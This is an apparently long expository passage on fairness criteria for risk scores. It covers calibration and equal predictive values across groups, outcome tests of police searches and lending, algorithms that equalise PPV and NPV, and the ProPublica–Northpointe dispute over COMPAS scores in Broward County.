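Whether this matters depends on who sees the score. If the board uses only the yes/no prediction, sex adds nothing to what the board knows. If officers also use the score to decide how closely to supervise people on parole, they will watch the highest-scoring women more closely than those women's risk warrants. An auditor who checks predictive values only at a cut-off of 0.5 would miss this problem. At a cut-off of 0.7, the PPVs are 90% for men and 75% for women.

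### What equality at every cut-off requires

When at least three score values occur in both groups, a calibrated score can have equal predictive values at every cut-off the board might choose only if the groups have identical score distributions.

To see why, list the values from highest to lowest as $s_1>s_2>\dots>s_m$, and let $p_i$ be the share of a group that scores $s_i$, which is above zero in both groups. A non-trivial cut-off is one that leaves at least one value on each side. If the top $k$ values lie above the cut-off, the PPV is the average score of the people who have them:

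$$\text{PPV}_k=\frac{p_1s_1+\dots+p_ks_k}{p_1+\dots+p_k}.$$

Now suppose that two groups have equal PPVs and equal NPVs at every non-trivial cut-off.

1. With only the top value above the cut-off, the PPV is $s_1$ in both groups whatever their shares are, so equality tells us nothing.
2. With the top two values above it, the PPV is a weighted average of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Where it falls between them depends only on the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_2$, so equal PPVs mean that both groups have the same ratio.
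3. Adding the third value makes the PPV a weighted average of the previous PPV and $s_3$. These are different numbers, because the previous PPV is above $s_2$. So the ratio of $p_1+p_2$ to $p_3$ must also be the same in both groups. Repeating this for each further value except the lowest shows that the groups have the same proportions among all the scores above the lowest one.
4. The lowest score needs the NPV. Put the cut-off so that only the two lowest values fall below it. The false omission rate is then a weighted average of $s_{m-1}$ and $s_m$, and equality fixes the ratio of $p_{m-1}$ to $p_m$.

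All the ratios now match. The shares in each group add up to one, so the shares match too. A group's base rate is its average score, so the base rates are also equal.

If there are only two values, step 1 is the whole argument. There is one non-trivial cut-off, the predictive values are equal automatically, and the groups are free to have different base rates. This is the equivalence for yes/no predictions again, and the proof shows how quickly it breaks down: a third score value is enough. (The same proof covers a test-fair score, provided that the outcome rate rises with every step up in the score.)

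The conclusion requires both predictive values to be equal across groups. For example, the 1,000 men could score as in the first table while 750 women score 0.2, 50 score 0.6 and 200 score 0.9. The two groups then have equal PPVs of 84% and 90% at the two cut-offs, although 52% of the men and 36% of the women fail. At the cut-off of 0.7, however, the NPVs are 73% for men and 78% for women.

At the cut-off of 0.5, though, those men and women have equal NPVs too. So conditional use accuracy equality at one cut-off is compatible with different base rates, even for a calibrated score with three values. It requires a coincidence in the score distributions, and it will be lost if the board later moves the cut-off. A tool's developer can promise the equality for a particular way of using the tool but, when base rates differ, cannot promise it for the score in general.

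The board could instead set separate cut-offs for men and women. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that this can equalise PPVs, but the board would then release a man and keep a woman in prison, or the reverse, when both pose the same risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) give one reason to resist this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Suppose every detention does the same harm, expressed as the number of crimes it would have to prevent to make up for it. Detaining someone is then worthwhile exactly when their risk exceeds that number, whatever their group. If nothing else counts, the best rule is a single cut-off for everyone.

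### Outcome tests of police searches and loans

Economists had run into the same difficulty when they tried to find out whether police officers or bank officials held different groups to different standards. They could often see how the decisions turned out, but not the standards themselves.

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which compares the success rates of decisions across groups. If loans to black borrowers are repaid more often than loans to white borrowers, the bank is presumably lending only to exceptionally reliable black applicants. If searches of black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are presumably searching black drivers on weaker evidence. A search is in effect a prediction that the driver is carrying something illegal, and the hit rate of searches is a PPV. So the test treats unequal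 PPVs as evidence of bias.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which the same search threshold produces different success rates. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell the types apart. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time. Because the success rate is lower for black drivers, Becker's test would indicate bias against them, even though officers applied the same standard to everyone.

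A double standard would show up in the marginal drivers, the ones whose risk only just meets the standard. But the hit rate is an average over everyone who meets the standard, including drivers far above it. Economists call those drivers infra-marginal, so this is known as the problem of infra-marginality. It is the same problem as in the parole board example, except that the officer's cut-off can't be observed directly.

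The outcome test works in one special case, which Simoiu and colleagues describe using a 2001 model by Knowles and others. In the model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the cost of searching against the chance of a find. In equilibrium the hit rate equals the search standard, so comparing hit rates is the same as comparing standards. This is like having only one score value above the cut-off, so that the average score there equals the score at the margin. Critics replied that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

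Even with search rates as well, we can't tell which group faces the lower standard. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical situations with identical statistics: officers search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of the other group and find it in 44%. In the first situation, the group searched more often faces the lower standard, 30% against 35%. In the second, it faces the higher one, 30% against 25%. The less-searched group's risks are more spread out in the second situation, so officers can more easily tell its guilty members from its innocent ones. Groups might differ in this way if, for instance, innocent members of one group expect harassment and look nervous, or if one group is better at hiding contraband.

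### Estimating the standard in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues then estimated the standards, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. They assumed that officers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold, which may vary with the driver's race and the department. They also assumed that the chances within each race and department follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that is fully determined by its average and a measure of its spread.

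That makes three unknowns for each combination of race and department, or 1,200 in all, against only 800 observed search rates and hit rates. To close the gap, they built each average and each spread from one contribution for the driver's race and one for the department, which brings the number of unknowns down to 606. These are the statewide results, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) for the thresholds:

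| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates are a poor guide to the thresholds. Black drivers' hit rate is only 3 points below white drivers', but their estimated threshold is less than half as high. Asian drivers' hit rate is 6 points below white drivers', which the outcome test would count as stronger evidence of bias, but their estimated threshold is about the same as white drivers'.

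If the estimates are right, the outcome test gave the wrong answer in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. By Becker's reasoning, the lower success rate for white drivers suggests bias against them. But the estimated search thresholds were 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, so black drivers faced the lower standard. According to the model, black drivers were four times as likely as white drivers to have a chance of contraband above 20%, and these high-risk cases raised the average success rate for searches of black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues found a plausible reason in the records. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by the sight of suspected contraband, and such searches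 succeed 52% of the time.

The model reproduced the observed search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates quite well, and the racial gap in thresholds persisted in simulations where officers' standards varied from stop to stop. But good fit can't establish the thresholds on its own, because different thresholds can produce the same rates, as the two hypothetical situations above show. The estimates must also depend partly on the shape of the curves. Simoiu and colleagues say it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh. So the study is good evidence that hit rates can be misleading, but somewhat weaker evidence about the exact standard in any one department.

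### When unequal success rates do reveal a double standard

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found a way to rely less on the shape of the curves. They illustrate infra-marginality with a bank that lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. Under this same standard, borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%. The group that repays more often also gets more loans, which would be surprising if the bank were holding it to a stricter standard. Gaebler and Goel therefore propose reporting discrimination in lending only when a group gets loans less often and repays them more often.

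If a bank approves a smaller share of one group's applicants, but that group's borrowers repay at a higher rate, the bank must be holding that group to a higher standard, provided that risk in the two groups satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property means that as the chance of repaying rises, one group's share of the applicants at each level only rises or only falls. The group with the higher base rate of repayment then has at least as large a proportion of its members above any common cut-off, and those members have at least as high an average chance of repaying. A common standard therefore can't give one group both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than the other.

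When the condition holds for calibrated scores, the group with the higher base rate has a PPV at least as high as the other group's, and an NPV no higher, at every common cut-off. The constructed score with base rates of 50% and 30% fits this pattern. The first parole table doesn't, because men are overrepresented at 0.9 and underrepresented at 0.6 but equally common at 0.2. As a result, men have both the higher base rate and, at a cut-off of 0.7, the higher NPV.

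When the condition does not hold, the combined test can give the wrong result. In an example from Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, a bank requires the same 50% chance of repayment from every applicant. It lends to 50% of one group, who repay 62% of the time, and to 38% of the other, who repay 67% of the time. The combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group, whose chances of repaying are more spread out.

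Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on online loans, bail decisions, police searches of pedestrians and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, when the combined test produced a conclusive result, it nearly always correctly identified the group that was discriminated against. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision makers had favoured.

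They then applied both tests to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 police agencies in California. For searches, the combined test suggests discrimination against a group if officers search its members more often and with less success. It suggested discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they did black people, which contradicts most other research on police searches.

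Gaebler and Goel could not check the condition in the California records, which were too incomplete, so they relied on the fact that it held approximately in the pedestrian data. The combined test also tends to miss moderate discrimination when base rates differ widely. It would be inconclusive in Raleigh, where officers searched black drivers more often and with a higher success rate.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that an algorithm's cut-off can usually be read directly, so an auditor doesn't need to infer it from success rates. If a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone and the score is calibrated by group, unequal PPVs are not evidence of a double standard. The conclusion depends on calibration. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies one cut-off to scores that underestimate how often one group repays. To get a loan, members of that group need a higher true chance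 of repayment than other applicants, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

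## Algorithms and experiments that equalise predictive values

The parole board can equalise the PPVs for men and women by adjusting a separate cut-off for each group. But conditional use accuracy equality also requires equal NPVs, and moving a group's cut-off changes both of its predictive values. Canetti and colleagues, in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, give an example where no pair of cut-offs works. Two groups have the same base rate, 50%, and the same nine possible scores, but the second group's scores cluster in the middle. Any cut-off that raises one of the second group's predictive values to the first group's level leaves the other too low.

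The board therefore needs more freedom than a cut-off provides. It can leave some cases undecided or use more complicated rules, which usually involve drawing lots.

### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues give each group two cut-offs. The tool predicts failure above the upper one and success below the lower one, and passes everyone in between to another decision maker. The PPV depends only on the upper cut-off and the NPV only on the lower one, so the board can adjust them separately. If the two cut-offs cross in some group, the board moves them apart, which can only raise that group's predictive values. It then raises the other group's values to match. The method always works when the score is calibrated by group and the groups have the same set of at least two scores.

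In the parole example with three scores, 500 of the 1,000 men score 0.2, 100 score 0.6 and 400 score 0.9. The corresponding numbers of women are 500, 400 and 100. If the tool gives no answer for anyone who scores 0.6, the PPV is 90% and the NPV is 80% for both sexes, but 400 women are left waiting for a decision, compared with 100 men.

For COMPAS scores of 5,278 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using two cut-offs per group made both predictive values approximately equal and left fewer than 20% of cases undecided. The resulting rule was much stricter for black defendants. Their scores tend to be higher, so their PPV above a common cut-off is also higher, and lowering it to match that of white defendants means predicting reoffending for black defendants with lower scores.

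A second method also equalises the error rates among the decided cases. It withholds decisions from some people at random, with probabilities that depend on their score and group, so that the remaining people in each group have the same distribution of scores. Any common cut-off then gives the groups equal PPVs, NPVs and error rates. On the COMPAS data, withholding decisions only from white defendants left about 25% of all defendants undecided, including two-thirds of white defendants. Withholding them only from black defendants left about 36% of all defendants undecided. Many of the undecided cases had very high or very low scores, where the tool's predictions were most confident.

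These equalities don't account for what happens to the undecided cases. A defendant may stay in jail until another hearing, and a delayed loan may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one. Canetti and colleagues point out that a further medical test may give an accurate diagnosis, whereas a judge deciding bail is "prone to a variety of errors and biases".

### Deciding every case with a continuous score

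In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) looked for the most profitable rule that decides every case. They assumed that scores can take any value between 0 and 1 and that each group has members across that whole range.

Equalising PPV alone already has odd results. Suppose a bank earns 7 units when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults, so it gains by lending to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The PPV here is the share of borrowers who repay. About 40% of one group would repay and about 60% of another. With a 30% cut-off for both groups, the PPVs are 51% and 63%. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable way to equalise the PPVs is to raise the cut-off to 44% for the first group and lower it to 8% for the second, which gives both a PPV of 60%. The group that was worse off to begin with then faces a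 cut-off more than five times as high as the other group's.

If the second group is only a tenth the size of the first, the bank chooses its rule mostly to suit the first group, and the best common PPV is 56%. About 60% of the second group would repay if the bank lent to all of them, so to reach 56%, it refuses those whose chance of repaying is above 84% and lends to everyone else. With the PPV fixed, the average profit per loan is fixed too, so the bank earns the most by lending to as many people as it can while keeping their average chance of repaying at 56%. Refusing the people likeliest to repay brings the average down to 56% with the fewest refusals.

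Requiring equal NPVs adds a further constraint. Once a group's PPV is fixed, its false omission rate (1 − NPV) depends only on how many people the bank selects, and the most profitable numbers usually give the groups different false omission rates. To equalise them, the bank must select fewer people in one group without changing the average chance of repayment among those it selects. It could, for instance, toss a weighted coin for everyone above some cut-off. Baumann and colleagues prove that, in every group but one, the best rule refuses some people who are more likely to repay than others it accepts.

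They also trained a model on the COMPAS data and equalised either PPV or the false omission rate, under three different weightings of the errors. In five of the six combinations, the resulting cut-off for detention was lower for non-white defendants than for white ones. Equalising PPV moved the cut-offs furthest when releasing someone who reoffends counted ten times as heavily as detaining someone who would not. The best common cut-off was then 0.15. Equalising the PPVs changed it to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, which would mean detaining almost all non-white defendants. When wrongful detention counted ten times as heavily instead, the best common cut-off was 0.85 and the PPVs were already equal. So the same model can pass or fail a test of equal PPV depending on how its user weighs the errors.

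### The predictive values that a score can reach

Real scores often have only a few values, as COMPAS does, so the continuous solution does not cover them. Benger and Ligett solved the problem exactly for group-calibrated scores with finitely many values. Their method needs only each person's score and group. It starts from the identity that a group's base rate is the average of its PPV and false omission rate, weighted by the selection rate.

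Suppose the board predicts failure for 20% of the women. Their base rate is fixed at 43%, so a higher PPV means a lower false omission rate. The board wants both, so each selection rate has one best combination of PPV and false omission rate.

To reach the best pair, the tool predicts failure for people in descending order of score until it fills its quota. If the quota has room for only some of the people with a given score, it chooses among them at random. Benger and Ligett call this a soft threshold. To fill its quota of 200 women, the tool selects all 100 who score 0.9 and 100 of the 400 who score 0.6. Of these, 90 and 60 respectively fail, so the PPV is 75%. Of the other 800 women, 280 fail, so the false omission rate is 35%.

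Varying the selection rate from 0 to 100% traces the edge of what each group's scores can achieve. These are some points on the two edges:

| Selection rate | Men: PPV | Men: false omission rate | Women: PPV | Women: false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 43% | 75% | 35% |
| 40% | 90% | 27% | 68% | 27% |
| 50% | 84% | 20% | 66% | 20% |
| 70% | 66% | 20% | 53% | 20% |

The board can also reach any worse pair between the edge and the base rate. If it ignored the scores and drew lots for everyone, the PPV and the false omission rate would both equal the base rate. It can move the pair along a straight line from the edge to that point by using the soft threshold for some people and lots for the rest, at the same selection rate. Together, these lines fill the group's region of achievable pairs.

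Conditional use accuracy equality requires a pair of PPV and NPV values that lies in both groups' regions. In this example, the men's scores separate high and low risks better. The men can match every pair that the women can reach with a PPV above the men's base rate of 52%, so the edge of the women's region is also the edge of the overlap.

### Choosing a pair, and why it takes lots

Suppose the board wants as few wrong predictions as possible. Over both groups together,

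$$\text{share of wrong predictions} = \text{base rate} + \text{selection rate}\times(1-2\times\text{PPV}).$$

For any given selection rate, a higher PPV means fewer mistakes, so the best pair must lie on the edge of the overlap. This also holds if one kind of mistake counts more than the other. Benger and Ligett's algorithm follows this edge piece by piece, solving a quadratic equation on each piece and comparing the result with the piece's two endpoints.

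In the parole example, the best shared pair is a PPV of 66% and a false omission rate of 20%, which the women already have with a cut-off of 0.5. For the men to match these rates, the identity requires a selection rate of $0.32/0.46$, or about 70%. The tool must therefore predict failure for 696 men, but only 500 score above the cut-off, so it draws the other 196 by lot from the 500 men who score 0.2. About 157 of those 196 would have succeeded on parole.

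Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, falls from 77.5% to 71.6%. The predictions for women do not change, so the whole loss comes from less accurate predictions for men.

Suppose the board also insists on a PPV of at least 75%, because it considers a wrongful prediction of failure serious. The best pair of values that both groups can share is then a PPV of 75% and a false omission rate of 35%. The women reach it with the soft threshold described above. The men need a selection rate of 42.5%, but a soft threshold at that rate would give them a PPV of 88% and a false omission rate of 25%, which the women's predictions cannot match. So the tool uses the soft threshold for about 63% of the men and draws lots for the others. It therefore predicts success for about 84 of the 400 men who score 0.9 and failure for about 78 of the 500 who score 0.2.

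Other rules would give the men the same two rates, but each would also predict success for some men while predicting failure for others who are less risky. This is typical, because a point on the edge of the overlap usually lies on the edge of only one group's region and inside the other's, where no threshold of any kind can reach it.

### When the regions do not overlap

A group's PPV can't exceed its highest score, and its false omission rate can't be lower than its lowest score. If the prediction carries any information, the PPV must also be above the group's base rate and the false omission rate below it. A PPV shared by two groups must therefore be above both base rates, and a shared false omission rate must be below both.

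Equalising predictive values can be impossible. If no woman scores above 0.4 and 52% of the men fail, the women's PPV is at most 40% and the men's is at least 52%. No rule based on these scores can make them equal, even if it assigns some predictions at random. In the extreme case, the score gives everyone their group's base rate. Each group then has only one achievable pair of predictive values, and the pairs differ if the base rates do.

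Benger and Ligett show that a degenerate rule can always satisfy sufficiency by giving everyone in one or both groups the same prediction, such as failure for every man and success for every woman. Equality becomes harder to achieve as the number of groups grows, because the same pair of predictive values must be attainable in every group. They suggest that with many groups it may be better to minimise the gaps than to insist on equality.

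### Results on credit, reoffending and income

Benger and Ligett tried the algorithm on three datasets. On each, they compared it with using a cut-off of 0.5 for every group, which gives the fewest mistakes when the scores are calibrated.

| Data | Groups | PPV before | False omission rate before | PPV after | False omission rate after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | White, black | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.8819 → 0.8676 |
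| COMPAS | White, black | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.6629 → 0.6563 |
| Income | Men, women | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.8190 → 0.8167 |

The credit data are FICO scores, and a "yes" predicts that the person will not default. The scores probably come from the same sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) used. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which also used that sample, defines a default as a debt left unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The best rule for black people was a plain cut-off, but the rule for white people could not be one.

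The COMPAS result is more of an illustration, because Benger and Ligett gave each of the ten scores its overall reoffending rate and treated these rates as correct for both races. This ignores any difference in what a score means for black and white defendants. The best rule predicts reoffending for every black defendant who scores 5 or more. No cut-off gives the required rates for white defendants, and the nearest is 6.

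The income experiment is the most realistic test, because the researchers built and calibrated the scores themselves. They trained a simple model to predict which Californians in a census survey earned more than $50,000, calibrated its scores separately for men and women, and applied the algorithm to people who were not in the model's training data. Across 100 repetitions, the algorithm reduced the PPV gap from an average of 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false omission rates from 3.3 points to 0.4. The remaining gaps arise because the calibration was approximate. Benger and Ligett prove that if every score is within some amount of the true outcome rate, neither gap can exceed twice that amount.

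### Who bears the cost

On the credit data, the false omission rate rose in both groups, so a larger share of the people refused credit would have repaid it, even though accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

Benger and Ligett do not report approval rates, but their other figures imply them. The approval rate falls from about 79% to 77% for white people and from about 32% to 15% for black people. Among people who would have repaid, the share refused rises from roughly a quarter to nearly 60% for black people and from about 6% to 7% for white people. Raising the black group's PPV from 0.79 to 0.91 requires a much stricter cut-off, and about two-thirds of the black people who lose their approval would have repaid.

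The size of the fall depends on the goal the researchers chose. Maximising accuracy treats refusing a good borrower as being as bad as lending to someone who defaults, but lenders are usually more cautious. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* gives a credit score of 620 as a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, which corresponds to a default rate of 18%, rather than the 50% that would maximise accuracy.

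On the COMPAS data, the same arithmetic implies that the share of black defendants predicted to reoffend rises from about 47% to 58%, while the share of white defendants stays close to 23%. Using different methods, Canetti and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues also found stricter treatment of black defendants.

There is a general reason for these results. If two groups, $a$ and $b$, have the same PPV and the same false omission rate, subtracting one group's identity from the other's gives

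$$\text{selection rate}_a-\text{selection rate}_b=\frac{\text{base rate}_a-\text{base rate}_b}{\text{PPV}-\text{false omission rate}}.$$

Unless the predictions are perfect, the denominator is less than 1, so the gap in selection rates is wider than the gap in base rates. The weaker the predictions, the wider it is. On the COMPAS data, a gap of about 11 points in base rates becomes a gap of 35 points in predictions, compared with 24 points under the common cut-off. The wider gap hurts the group with the lower base rate when a "yes" is a loan, and the group with the higher base rate when a "yes" is a prediction of crime. In these data, the black group is the one hurt in both cases.

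The board still has some choice about how the gap arises. Benger and Ligett also looked for the shared pair that comes closest to error rate balance. On the COMPAS data, this pair has a PPV of 0.68 and a false omission rate of 0.36, which are the rates that black defendants had under the common cut-off. Predictions for black defendants therefore stay the same, while the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend falls from about 24% to 14%. Accuracy is 0.6526, which is 0.4 percentage points below that of the best rule, which instead treats black defendants more harshly.

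### Rules that use race or sex

Nearly all these methods require each person's group as an input and use it to treat people with the same risk differently. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A bank that refused a black applicant and accepted a white applicant with the same chance of repaying would find the decision hard to defend, even if it aimed to make approvals equally reliable across groups.

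Many lenders could not apply such a rule by race. The Federal Reserve notes that creditors generally may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI*, a law journal article, describes the prohibition as also covering the identification of a borrower's race, so lenders may not be able to get round it by inferring race from a name and address. These lenders can't easily check whether their predictive values are equal across racial groups, let alone equalise them.

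Courts and parole boards often know a person's race and sex, but as public bodies they must respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Wisconsin has gender-specific risk tools, so the use of sex is not ruled out everywhere. However, those tools use sex to estimate risk more accurately, so that a man and a woman with the same score pose the same risk. The algorithms described here start from scores that already have this property and then give the man and the woman different predictions. An official who could justify using sex to estimate risk would need a separate argument for giving different predictions to people who pose the same risk.

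One version of the undecided-cases method avoids the problem by making predictions only for people with the highest or lowest possible score. The same rule then applies to everyone, and a calibrated score automatically gives equal predictive values. With COMPAS, only defendants who scored 1 or 10 would get a prediction.

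## Audits of risk scores in use, and why they disagreed about bias

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, and Northpointe, the company that made the COMPAS risk score, each compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found the score biased against black defendants, while Northpointe found no such bias. They used the same records and disagreed mostly because they chose different denominators.

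### The same defendants, counted two ways

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. The reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. About 4% of a sample of 400 had errors. They counted someone as reoffending if the police made a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed hearings. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe labels 5 to 7 "medium" and its guide says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies.

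Of the 7,214 people in the final count, 6,150 were black or white:

| Defendants | Predicted to reoffend | Of these, reoffended | Predicted not to reoffend | Of these, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,174 | 1,369 | 1,522 | 532 |
| White | 854 | 505 | 1,600 | 461 |

All the rates in the dispute follow from these eight numbers:

| Defendants | Base rate | Selection rate | PPV | NPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
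|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51% | 59% | 63% | 65% | 45% | 28% |
| White | 39% | 35% | 59% | 71% | 23% | 48% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score above 4. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe replied that the PPVs were about equal, meaning that black and white defendants flagged by the tool are about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the score, but that defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly flags, see it very differently.

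Conditional use accuracy equality requires equal NPVs as well as equal PPVs, and the NPVs here differ. The gap in PPV is 3.8 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of 3.9, so the data are barely compatible with equal PPVs. The gap in NPV is 6.1 points with a margin of 3.3. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants. If that gap is a bias, it is the opposite of the one ProPublica alleged, because it means that the tool underestimated black defendants' risk.

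Unequal predictive values need not mean that the score is biased, because even a test-fair score can have them at a cut-off. ProPublica's charts show white defendants concentrated at the lowest scores and black defendants spread evenly from 1 to 10. Among people who scored 1 to 4, a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants will therefore have scored 3 or 4.

### The reply from calibration

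To find out whether the scores themselves meant the same thing for both groups, someone had to compare people with the same score. Three criminologists did so in a reply to ProPublica published that September. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, used ProPublica's own file for 5,278 black and white defendants, and a smaller file of 3,967 for violent crime. These are the shares arrested again within two years:

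| COMPAS label | Any offence: white | Any offence: black | Violent offence: white | Violent offence: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

They then fitted regressions that predict a new arrest. With only age and sex in the model, the odds of arrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. When they added the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. A ratio of 1.09 would raise a 50% chance of arrest to about 52%. The relationship between score and arrest was also equally steep for the two groups.

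This is reasonably good evidence that the general score was close to test-fair by race. The regression doesn't test the definition exactly, because it compares people of the same age and sex as well as the same score, and a parole officer who knows only the score would want the comparison without those adjustments. The evidence on violent crime is weaker. The odds ratio was 1.24, which could mean a difference of about 5 points among high-risk defendants. It was not significant either, but the file had fewer than 700 violent reoffenders, so there could still be a real gap.

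Flores and colleagues also reported that the score ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Similar AUCs have little bearing on test fairness. If Northpointe had added two points to every black defendant's score, the ranking among black defendants would be the same, but a score of 7 would correspond to a different rate of reoffending for them.

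Their other complaints concerned ProPublica's design. One was that COMPAS was built for people on supervision after sentencing, whereas ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. That limits what the data say about COMPAS in its intended use, but Broward County was using it on exactly these people. Another was that ProPublica had lumped medium scores with high ones. Flores and colleagues redid the count with only scores of 8 to 10 treated as predictions of reoffending:

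| | PPV | NPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75% | 56% | 14% | 62% |
| White | 73% | 65% | 5% | 80% |

At the higher cut-off, the false positive rates are much lower, as they point out, but the black rate is now nearly three times the white rate, up from about twice. The PPVs are closer than at the lower cut-off and the NPVs are further apart, by 9 points, as one would expect when the cut-off rises on a score that is close to test-fair.

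The high-risk label was less predictive for women than for men, a failure that got much less attention. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men labeled high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The label covers scores of 8, 9 and 10. A different mix of these scores among men and women could explain some of the 14-point gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless the three scores carry very different risks. Northpointe sold a separate version of the score for women, which Broward County did not use.

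### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova analysed the same 6,150 people and found both sides' figures to be correct. The score was approximately calibrated. At a cut-off of 0 the tool flags everybody, so the PPVs are simply the base rates, 51% and 39%, but from a cut-off of 4 upwards they were equal within sampling error. The error rates differed at every cut-off above 0. (The claim about PPV is a little fragile. In the 5,278 cases that Flores and colleagues used, the gap at a cut-off of 4 is 5.5 points with a margin of 4.3.)

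She explained this with an identity that links the PPV, the base rate $p$ and the two error rates in a group of $N$ people.

1. Of the $pN$ people who reoffend, the tool flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ true positives.
2. True positives are a share PPV of all the people flagged, so for every true positive there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives.
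3. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend. The $N$ cancels.

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR}).$$

For black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is 0.45. For white defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, and their product is 0.23. Northpointe's figures can be derived from the base rates and error rates that ProPublica published, because solving for the PPVs gives about 0.63 for black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants.

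The first factor is the group's odds of reoffending, which no tool can change. If Northpointe had made both the PPVs and the false negative rates equal across the two groups, the second and third factors would also have been equal, but the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 1.63 times (1.06/0.65) the rate for white defendants.

There is one way out if only the PPVs have to be equal. A tool that never makes a false positive has a PPV of 1 in every group, the second factor is zero, and both false positive rates are zero whatever the base rates. Such a tool might still miss many reoffenders. Requiring equal NPVs closes this gap. Exchanging the two outcomes in the derivation gives

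$$\text{FNR}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{1-\text{NPV}}{\text{NPV}}\times(1-\text{FPR}),$$

so with no false positives and equal NPVs, the false negative rates differ unless the NPV is also 1. Leaving aside tools that get every prediction of one kind wrong, conditional use accuracy equality and error rate balance are compatible only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Chouldechova considered lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate while holding the black PPV at the white level of 59%. The tool would then have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. If black defendants instead had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would be about 70%, against 59% for white defendants. She thought that giving up equal PPVs might be preferable in at least some cases, and that even small departures from equal PPVs allow a wide choice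 of error rates.

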